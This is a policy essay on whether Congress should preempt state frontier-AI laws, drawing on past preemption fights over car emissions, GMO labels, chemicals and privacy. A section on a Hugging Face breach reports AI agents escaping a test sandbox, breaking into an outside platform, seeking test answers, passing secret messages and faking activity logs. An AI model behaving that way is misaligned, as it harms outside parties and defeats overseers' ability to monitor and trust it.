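The example's most serious problem is that advocates do not control state legislatures. They can lobby for more laws, but they cannot make legislatures pass them or promise to stop them in return for a good federal bill. Companies do not need such a promise if Congress bars further state laws, so preemption is worth more to them than an agreement with advocates. Advocates also could not decide how closely the state laws would match, because Hochul made a close match a condition of signing New York's.

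Safety advocates also cannot bind each other. Twenty organizations signed the September 2026 letter setting out minimum demands for a federal law, and any of them could later endorse a weaker bill. That endorsement might give a hesitant senator enough political cover to vote for the bill. Schelling explained that public demands can strengthen a negotiator because visibly retreating from them would damage the negotiator's reputation. This works only if retreating would hurt the negotiator and the other side knows it. A group that cares more about getting some federal law than about its standing with the other signatories may endorse a weaker bill anyway.

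Leicht recommended beginning talks in private because safety groups that showed they were willing to deal would lose standing with their allies if the talks failed. Private talks would make it easier to explore a compromise, but they would also weaken the kind of commitment Schelling described, which depends on publicity. So advocates may have to choose between exploring a deal and being able to refuse one convincingly.

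Other groups also have to accept a deal, or at least fail to stop it. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, called the Great American AI Act, resembled the stronger law in the example because it combined audits with a three-year bar on state laws. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

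Opposition to a broad moratorium on state AI laws helps protect those laws but makes them harder to trade for a federal transparency law. As Leicht pointed out, child safety groups and unions could easily join safety advocates against a moratorium because it threatened every group's preferred laws. They have much less reason to support a bill about frontier risk. He also warned that legislators may drop provisions without strong backing when a large bill nears passage, and he doubted that other groups would risk their own gains to keep the frontier rules in the bill.

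Even senators who want a law disagree about how far it should go. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were divided over how far to go on AI safety in the bill that then seemed most likely to produce action that year. Even if companies and advocates agreed on terms they both preferred to the state laws, they would still need these senators to write the terms into a bill and find the votes.

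## What happened when earlier state laws led to federal bargaining

Companies in several industries have asked Congress to replace state laws with a national rule, with results ranging from a stronger federal regulator to no law at all. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed this history in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and found that Congress does not usually override state laws on a new technology without putting a federal rule in their place. Federal action was most likely when supporters of regulation could compromise with companies that feared a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one, which is consistent with DeShazo and Freeman's account of defensive preemption. The best time to act seemed to be after conflicting state laws had started to multiply but before they were deeply entrenched.

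### Car emissions

California developed the country's first vehicle emissions standards in the 1960s in response to smog over Los Angeles. It was the largest state market for new cars. According to EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act*, pressure from the state led manufacturers to promise exhaust devices by the 1967 model year.

Automakers had opposed California's rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that once the rules were law, the companies argued that California was a special case and that nobody else needed to follow it. They asked for national standards only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965. According to the blog Automobile and American Life (2019), federal officials based the first standards, which applied to 1968 models, on California's.

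In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new cars. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2024) explains that early discussions favored preempting all 50 states, but California's congressional delegation negotiated an exception. The law lets a state apply for a waiver if it had adopted emissions standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had. The state's standards must be at least as protective overall as the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant the waiver unless it finds one of three specified defects. California has made more than 100 requests since 1967. By August 2024 the federal government had refused only one, in 2008, and reversed that refusal a year later. It had also withdrawn one waiver, in 2019.

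Congress later allowed other states to adopt standards identical to California's. By 2024, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. California estimated that it and these states accounted for more than 40% of new cars and other light vehicles registered in 2023. Automakers therefore faced two sets of standards instead of fifty, and Fu and Phillips-Robins think the industry had learned it could tolerate two.

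Historians and advocates differ on how much the threat of state laws mattered. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Environmental Protection* concludes that industry is "better motivated by fear than science." But Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a history of early emissions rules, describes other states' laws as far less ambitious than California's. Automakers must therefore have been reacting mainly to what those states might do next. *A History of Federal Air Pollution Control*, a 1969 article in the *Ohio State Law Journal*, attributes the Clean Air Act of 1963 largely to growing awareness that air pollution harmed health and property. By that account, Congress was already taking a larger role before automakers asked it to.

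California's exception has lasted nearly 60 years, but its opponents have gotten around the Senate's 60-vote rule by using the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a federal regulation by simple majority. In 2025, after Toyota, General Motors and other automakers lobbied for relief, Congress used it to rescind California's authority to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035. The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026. Guillén (2026) reported in *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* that if Congress repeals these too, automakers would face no federal or state limits on greenhouse gases from tailpipes.

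California sued, arguing that a waiver is not a regulation. A federal judge blocked the EPA's move on September 2 (Shepardson, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, 2026). Senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn that ruling in November, but by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote (Shepardson, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*, 2026). Any exception Congress made for California's AI law would protect the state better if it were written into the statute than if it depended on an agency's approval.

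### Labels on genetically engineered food

In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food from July 1, 2016. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws, but theirs would take effect only if enough other states did the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Labeling Genetically Engineered Foods* (2016) notes that labeling measures on the ballot in California, Colorado and Washington had all failed. Still, about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending.

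Food companies first tried to get rid of Vermont's law without accepting a similar federal one. They sued, arguing that existing federal food laws preempted it, but a court dismissed that argument except for meat labels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Implications of State GE Food Labeling Laws*. They also sought a federal law that would make labels voluntary and stop states from requiring them. The House passed such a bill in July 2015, but a similar Senate bill failed in March 2016 because supporters could not get the votes to end debate.

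By then Vermont's deadline was close. Consumer Reports' *Labels on Genetically Engineered Food Coming Soon* listed Campbell Soup, Mars, ConAgra, General Mills and Kellogg among the companies that had decided to label their products nationwide. In MPR News' *How little Vermont got big food companies to label GMOs* (2016), a General Mills executive said that separate labels for one state would significantly raise costs.

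On June 23 the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Agriculture Committee, Pat Roberts and Debbie Stabenow, announced a compromise. Companies nationwide would have to disclose genetically modified ingredients, but they could use a symbol or a phone-scannable code instead of the plain words Vermont required. The industry's main lobbying group had opposed mandatory labels but backed the deal, while labeling advocates criticized it (Jalonick 2016, *Compromise for GMO food labeling rules struck in Senate*). The Senate passed the bill 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117. President Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

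The federal law was weaker than Vermont's in several ways. It set no penalties for failing to disclose. The Department of Agriculture's rule left out refined oils and sugars with no detectable modified DNA, and companies did not have to comply until January 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard*. The lawyers Harrison and Jackson (2017) concluded that the ban on state labeling laws took effect immediately, even though the federal standard was not yet in place. If they were right, companies went almost five and a half years without a binding duty to label.

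But the federal law covered the whole country, and Mintz's *Senate Passes Bill Requiring Labeling for Genetically Engineered Foods* (2016) found that it had fewer exemptions than Vermont's. In October 2025 advocates also regained some of what they had lost, when a federal appeals court rejected the exclusion of refined foods and told a lower court to strike down the rules allowing scannable codes. Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025) cautioned that the old rules would stay in effect until the lower court and the department acted.

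The department estimated that the federal standard would bring benefits of $190 million to $565 million a year, mostly by sparing companies the cost of complying with differing state laws. Only Vermont's law had ever taken effect, so much of that saving must have come from avoiding laws that other states might have enforced later. This supports the idea that companies will make concessions to avoid future state laws as well as existing ones.

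Manatt's *Agreement Reached on Bipartisan Federal GMO Food Labeling Bill* attributes the compromise to a desire to preempt Vermont's rule before it took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins think companies worried more about what the rule required and whether other states would copy it. They add that experts broadly agreed GMO foods posed no extra risk, which made a strict labeling law harder to defend. Neither account fully explains why disclosure became mandatory. The House had been willing to override Vermont in exchange for voluntary labels, and the terms improved only after a Senate minority blocked that version.

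Advocates had done better on food labeling a generation earlier. In the late 1980s, many states considered bills on nutrition labels, and manufacturers lobbied Congress to preempt them. State leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress instead wrote tough rules, which states could enforce but not change. A federal law that preempts state rules can therefore still set strong requirements, at least when legislators insist on them.

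### Toxic chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had little practical power over chemicals already on the market. It had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome way to control it. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos, and the EPA rarely used this power for decades afterward.

States filled part of the gap. In 1986, California voters had approved Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. In the 2000s, several states restricted certain flame retardants or chemicals in children's products. Washington State required manufacturers to report chemicals of concern in their children's products.

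Chemical manufacturers came to support a stronger federal law if it would also limit state restrictions. The states' influence on this change is hard to determine because the European Union had adopted stricter chemical rules in 2006, large retailers were dropping products that worried their customers, and the industry wanted to restore public trust in federal oversight.

In 2013 Senators Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat, and David Vitter, a Republican, introduced a compromise bill. Senator Barbara Boxer of California and several state attorneys general objected that it would override too much state law. Congress passed a much-revised version in 2016, with only 12 votes against it in the House, and Obama signed it on June 22. The new law dropped the "least burdensome" test and required the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule. The agency also had to make a safety finding on each new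 chemical before companies could sell it.

States kept the restrictions they had imposed before April 22, 2016, and could keep using older laws such as Proposition 65. They generally cannot impose new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the EPA is evaluating it, and the agency's final decision usually displaces newer state restrictions on the same uses and risks. States may still require companies to report information that federal law does not require. A federal AI law built this way could stop states from restricting models but let them require additional disclosures from developers.

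The stronger federal powers were slow to produce results. The EPA did not finalize a ban on chrysotile asbestos, the only type still imported, until March 2024.

### Consumer privacy

California's privacy law itself came from a bargain. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, gathered enough signatures to put a privacy initiative on the state ballot, and offered to withdraw it if legislators passed a similar law in time. Technology companies disliked both options, but legislators can amend an ordinary statute much more easily than an initiative. The legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act on June 28, the last day to withdraw the initiative. The act let residents see and delete the personal information that companies held about them, and stop its sale. In 2020 voters strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it.

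Within months of California's 2018 privacy law, large technology and telecommunications companies told Congress they would support a federal privacy law that overrode state ones. Virginia passed its own law in 2021, and about 20 states had broad privacy laws by the end of 2024. Many resembled Virginia's, which business groups preferred to California's. As more states adopted similar and fairly tolerable rules, companies may have had less reason to make concessions to get a federal law.

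A House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2 in July 2022. The bill would have limited the data companies could collect, given individuals a restricted right to sue and overridden most state privacy laws. Supporters considered it stronger than California's law in important respects, but California officials thought it would weaken existing protections and stop the state from improving them. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, sided with the state's objections, and the bill never reached the floor. Another obstacle besides preemption was that Maria Cantwell, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, considered the bill's enforcement provisions too weak.

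In April 2024 Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, released the American Privacy Rights Act, another bill that would have preempted state laws. Civil rights groups turned against it when a new draft dropped its protections against discrimination, and House Republican leaders also opposed it. A House committee canceled its vote on the bill in June. Because neither bill passed, California kept its law, but people in states without a privacy law gained no federal protections.

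### Comparing the outcomes

| Case | Did state law bring industry to the table? | Was the federal law stronger or weaker? | Did waiting help advocates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Yes, once several states were considering rules | Similar at first, and California could go further | Unclear, but California gained by having acted early |
| Food labels | Yes | Weaker than Vermont's, but national | Yes, because voluntary labels became mandatory |
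| Chemicals | Partly, along with European rules and pressure from retailers | Stronger regulator, with limits on new state restrictions | Probably, because the final law protected more state rules than the 2013 bill |
| Privacy | Yes | No law passed, and the two sides disputed the 2022 bill's strength | It saved California's law but did not produce a federal one |

State laws were better at getting companies to ask for a federal law than at securing good terms. The terms depended partly on how much the states had not already done. State chemical laws covered a small share of the chemicals in use, and no state could match the EPA's power to review new ones before sale, so advocates had much to gain from a stronger federal agency. Vermont's law already required the label that advocates wanted, so Congress could offer them little except wider coverage. A federal copy of SB 53 would similarly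 offer safety advocates little, especially if developers already publish one safety framework for the whole country. Advocates would have more to gain from a federal law that created an expert regulator, as they did from the chemicals reform.

Waiting seems to have helped most when advocates had already turned down a specific offer and their allies could block it. The labeling groups got mandatory disclosure four months after the voluntary bill failed in the Senate. The 2024 privacy bill was not clearly better than the 2022 one, and it collapsed sooner. The improvements in the food and chemicals bills cannot be credited to waiting alone, because the sponsors, committee leaders and public debate also changed in the meantime.

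### How far the cases apply to AI

Fu and Phillips-Robins found in September 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting state AI laws had not arrived. Three states were considering bills on the most advanced models, with largely similar transparency requirements. They still thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, because developers sell much the same product nationwide and the federal government is better placed to hire technical experts and assess national security threats. The frontier laws states have enacted since then mostly match, so they have created little of the conflict that pushed automakers and food companies toward Congress.

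Complying with different state rules also costs less when companies are publishing documents than when they are making goods. A food company that labels products for one state has to print different packages and keep them separate until they reach the store. A developer can write one safety framework that satisfies the strictest state and post it online. Differences between state transparency laws are therefore unlikely to worry AI companies as much as differences between labeling laws worried food companies. State rules on what a model may do, or on whether a company may release it, would be more like the emissions standards that led automakers to seek a national law.

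The small number of frontier developers could help or hurt advocates. A few companies can agree on a position and lobby for it more easily than thousands of food manufacturers can, but a single large developer that departs from the others' position, as Anthropic did over SB 53, also has more influence. Of the four cases, the car industry is the most similar, since a few manufacturers made most American cars in the 1960s. But engineers understood cars fairly well, while experts still disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, so Congress has no settled view like the one it relied on for genetically engineered food.

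Delay would matter more for AI than it did for food or chemicals. Food companies had until 2022 to comply with a law signed in 2016, and the asbestos ban came almost eight years after the chemicals reform. Over a similar period, AI developers would probably release many generations of models. If Congress overrode state laws immediately and left an agency to write the federal rules, the most important models might appear while no binding rules were in force. Safety advocates could reduce this risk by insisting that state laws stay in effect until the federal rules take effect.

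Fast-changing technology also makes it harder to choose a permanent boundary between state and federal power. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress often returned to the question as technologies developed, and Bullock draws on similar history to argue for preempting narrow categories of state law in steps. But the 2016 food law has no expiry date, and Congress has tried for years to reopen the privacy question without success. Advocates who accept a weak law hoping to improve it later would be relying on a future Congress to act.

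These four cases cannot show how often state laws lead to good federal ones, because they were chosen as cases where states acted first and Congress then bargained. They leave out cases where industries defeated state bills before Congress became involved, and cases where companies accepted the state laws. The four are also not fully independent, since the same Congress passed the food and chemicals laws and the same president signed them less than six weeks apart. The Republican Congress and the Democratic president both had reasons to compromise that summer, and anything unusual about the politics of the time could have affected both results.

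## Whether matching state laws already form a national standard

Safety advocates have less reason to make concessions for a federal transparency law if state laws already serve as a national standard. But even if matching rules in a few large states bind every leading developer everywhere, it doesn't follow that a federal law would add little, because those rules could still leave out much of what Congress could require.

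Before New York had finished amending its RAISE Act, Danny Tobey of the law firm DLA Piper described the California and New York laws as "bicoastal pillars for what may become a de facto federal standard" in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel popularized the term "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. It describes how strict rules in a large, rich market can spread to other places, as California's car emissions standards did. Companies have to meet the strict rules to sell in that market. Once they have paid to comply, they have less reason to oppose the same rules elsewhere, and may even favor them because their rivals would face the same costs.

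A state's law can set a national standard only if the state's market is too large for companies to ignore and leaving it would cost more than complying. It must also be hard to make a separate version for everywhere else. If a company can cheaply sell one product in California and another in Texas, California's rule will affect only the product sold in California.

Frontier developers meet these conditions fairly well. California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the US population, and several leading developers are headquartered in California. Bradford Newman of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland told Cybersecurity Law Report that large developers would have to build everything around the strictest rules unless they pulled out of some places. Tokmakov (2026) argues in *The State AI Law War* that most software companies cannot block users state by state, so they design their products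 for the strictest state they cannot avoid.

Companies do not always work this way. Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster said her firm usually sets a baseline covering 90% of a client's obligations under all laws, then adds steps for particular states. Some companies take the risk of stopping near the baseline. A rule in only one state may therefore spread less than a rule that several states share.

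It is also hard to tell how much of the common practice comes from California. Leading developers were publishing some of this information before SB 53, and European rules also push them to do so. CSIS found that safety frameworks, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation recur in American and international rules, and that the European Union's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law. Without SB 53, many developers would probably keep publishing frameworks for a while, so the state laws matter most for a developer that wants to stop.

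### Which duties reach the whole country

Safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models are available nationwide as soon as a developer posts them online. A developer is also likely to follow one framework wherever its customers live, so people in every state benefit if California's attorney general makes the company keep its promises. From 2028, auditors hired under the Illinois law will probably check that same framework.

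Incident reports are shared much less widely. Developers send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, according to the bill's text on CounselStack. Officials may pass them to the federal government. The public will get only anonymized annual summaries, beginning in 2027, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. An official in Ohio would therefore depend on the company or another state to find out about an incident.

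The summaries of risks from internal use also go to a state office. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing their contents. They find this confusing, because companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, and the federal government would take the lead if one of those models threatened national security.

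Whistleblower protection depends on where people work. New York's act provides none, so a safety researcher in a company's New York office may have weaker protection than a colleague in San Francisco. Most of the relevant employees live in California, which limits how many people the gap affects.

### OpenAI's reverse federalism

OpenAI has argued more openly than any other developer for using matching state laws as a national standard. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls the plan "reverse federalism." In the spring of 2026, while Illinois was still considering its audit law, he explained in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that he wanted several big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard." Lehane thought these states would adopt rules no matter what OpenAI did, so the company could only influence what kind.

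Lehane took the idea from the technology industry's campaign on privacy, in which lobbyists won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time because government oversight would give the public more confidence in AI.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, was skeptical and told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 53 and then pressed Governor Hochul to bring New York's bill into line with it. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom denied that any one company had engineered his AI policy. But OpenAI endorsed audits in Illinois, which Calvin had expected it to oppose. So OpenAI's idea of a matching law became stricter within a few months.

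On June 2, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, the blueprint would write the main state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block a release. A developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

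Lehane was less direct about preemption the following month. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), he asked states to align on safety frameworks with public risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond these but accepted that state laws would not all be identical. He also wrote that state and federal efforts should reinforce one another.

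He also called a federal framework "essential." OpenAI therefore agrees with the first half of the claim, that matching state laws can act as a national standard, but rejects the second half. It wants the state laws to serve as a model for the federal law.

### Anthropic's stricter state bills

Anthropic has instead backed increasingly strict state bills, starting with SB 53 and followed by measures in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Tokmakov quotes the explanation that Cesar Fernandez, who heads Anthropic's work with state and local governments, gave Politico: "Transparency and self-reporting, we don't believe are sufficient anymore." Anthropic is also still pursuing federal legislation and has circulated a bill of its own.

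The two companies disagreed most sharply over Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for some catastrophes, including those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. Fernandez told Fortune (2026) that good transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card." If states had copied the bill, their matching laws would have protected companies more than the public.

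Anthropic's approach makes fuller use of the California effect. When every developer has to meet the strictest state's rule, that state can set a national standard without the others matching it. But each stricter law also revives the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, which makes companies more willing to make concessions in exchange for preemption.

Massachusetts is now the main test of whether state laws match. Anthropic endorsed an early version of the state's frontier AI bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, public reports on the results, and enforcement by the state attorney general. On July 21, OpenAI endorsed a different version with none of these requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

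The Massachusetts Senate went further than either. On July 24 it passed an economic development bill that would require independent evaluations at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026) explains in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Illinois auditors check only compliance, while a Massachusetts evaluator would judge the model's dangers independently of the company's own framework. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

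Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, replied that inconsistent rules create confusion instead of safety. He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. By September, Google had sided with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

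Massachusetts has only about 2% of the US population, so a developer could leave it more easily than it could leave California. But a developer that stayed would have to publish review findings that anyone in the country could read. Because the state could not act on those findings, most developers would probably decide that the reviews cost less than withdrawing.

The proposal may not become law. The House passed its version of the bill 148 to 2 without any frontier provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the bills since July 30. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that they were still talking on December 3. The bill dies unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5.

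Even supporters of the Massachusetts frontier provisions would like Congress to act. Barry Finegold, the state senator who sponsored the provisions, said that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). Governor Maura Healey has also called for federal rules, NewBostonPost reported in September (*Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’*, 2026).

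### What SB 53 has made companies do

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, long enough to give some evidence about compliance. Some companies' promises are much more detailed than others'. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, singles out xAI for publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. He thinks the framework complies with the law, and that California has no realistic way to demand as much detail as xAI's competitors provide.

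OpenAI wrote more specific commitments and has faced accusations of breaking them. Its framework called for safeguards against behavior such as deception and sabotage for models it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with that rating.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but Calvin thought the wording was clear. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company had no definitive test for such independence and relied on substitutes. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

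The Midas Project made a second complaint in September. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

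OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its safety work. But the Midas Project pointed out that this policy does not assess loss of control. If the group is right about all three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

The second complaint is easier to assess than the first because anyone can check whether a report assigns the tiers. SB 53 made that check possible by requiring OpenAI to publish its commitments and follow them. But the Midas Project would have had much less to check at a company that promised as little as xAI. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, and the New York and Illinois laws, which copied its basic design, may do so too. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" could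 help if regulators enforce it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters to measure how well they could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models used an unknown flaw to reach the internet and searched for the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

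OpenAI may not have had to report the breach to any state. Arnold and Llerena explain that Illinois defines a critical safety incident as narrowly as California and New York do. Because the breach injured nobody, it could qualify only as deception by a model. That category requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, which they thought would be the hardest requirement to meet.

An official from California's emergency office told legislators on August 10 that the office had concluded the breach "did not meet the threshold." Later that month, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, reported on the episode. Mission Local writes that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the case for deception stronger than it looked in July. But the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was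 never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The states copied the same definition, so their laws share its gap, and none of them clearly required a report. New York's original rule covered some failures of technical controls even without harm, and OpenAI would have had a harder time arguing that it did not apply. If New York had kept that rule, one state's law could have led to a report.

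On August 21, OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap by amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals if the state extended them to more companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that the legislative session was in its last days, leaving little time to pass the changes.

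### Enforcement so far

Officials from states without frontier laws were among the first to threaten OpenAI over the breach. On August 3, fifteen attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, told the company to preserve its records and stop the kind of test that had gone wrong. Their letter cited consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). No attorney general from California, New York or Illinois signed it.

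California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, notes that the US Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up a similar inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

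California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

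States could sue over public nuisance and deception long before SB 53, although SB 53 has its own ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The case is good evidence that a state can take legal action against a leading developer, but weaker evidence that it needed a frontier law to do so. Preemption proposals, including the Great American AI Act, often exempt laws that apply to businesses generally. Some of the legal claims that states have used against OpenAI might therefore remain available even if Congress overrode SB 53.

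The Midas Project based its allegations directly on SB 53, but no penalty appears to have followed. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Eleven months is a short time for a new law, and the attorney general may be investigating privately. But so far outsiders have done much of the visible checking of companies' promises.

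### What states cannot easily supply

Congress could give a federal agency the power to turn general duties into detailed rules. The Great American AI Act would have let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of the documents companies publish, which would have allowed it to address a framework like xAI's. California cannot do this without another statute, and Bullock points out that the Illinois law does not explicitly grant the power to write rules.

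New York does have that power, although Bullock doubts that a state financial agency could regulate California software companies as rigorously as Commerce could. By contrast, Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine told Cybersecurity Law Report that the agency was one of the country's most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators. It has no track record with frontier developers yet.

Auditors are another weak point. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete by going easy on clients, with only the distant risk of a lawsuit to deter them. The Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license auditors, police their conflicts of interest and revoke licenses.

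California has since answered part of this criticism. On September 9 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organizations can check AI systems against state law, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An auditor from the California registry could presumably do the audits Illinois requires. Together the two states would then have both an audit requirement and a registry of auditors, though a registry is probably a weaker check than a federal license. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported that Newsom said the technology demanded action "from every level of government."

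States would find it hardest to match the federal government on national security. Evaluators may need classified information about weapons and foreign hackers to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Lehane argues that states should leave this work to federal experts with access to classified systems. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, since its blueprint would not let those experts block a release. But Arnold and Llerena also expect federal agencies to play the central role.

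CSIS reports that CAISI, the federal AI testing center, already has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. These agreements are voluntary, so a federal law would add the most if it made such testing compulsory and paid for enough staff to do it. A law that only copied SB 53 would not require the testing or fund the staff.

### The argument for building federal capacity

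Bullock's main reason for wanting a federal law would hold even if the state laws worked well. He thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and perhaps within two, and that governments might then need to intervene far more heavily than any transparency law does. He thinks the federal government would almost certainly have to do this work, because it has far more staff, expertise and money than any state and because the Constitution makes it responsible for national security. An agency cannot build the necessary skills in days or even months, so he argues that Congress should start now, with transparency and audits as early practice.

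Events in June 2026 support Bullock's point about preparation. The Commerce Department, worried about the advanced hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Fable 5, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock objects that the government had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process, though he does not say whether the decision was right.

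The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or even some weapons risks, and that OpenAI's blueprint leaves CAISI to develop them with the companies it would test. The lack of methods fits Bullock's argument better than it fits the case for waiting until the science improves, because an agency that had spent several years working on them would be more useful in a crisis than one that had just opened.

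A more serious objection is that the agency might not use its powers. The Great American AI Act would have put Commerce in charge, and Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. A reluctant department could write weak rules or leave the agency understaffed. Bullock replies that the legal powers would still exist when events or a new administration made officials willing to use them. He adds that some officials had already changed their minds after Anthropic announced Mythos.

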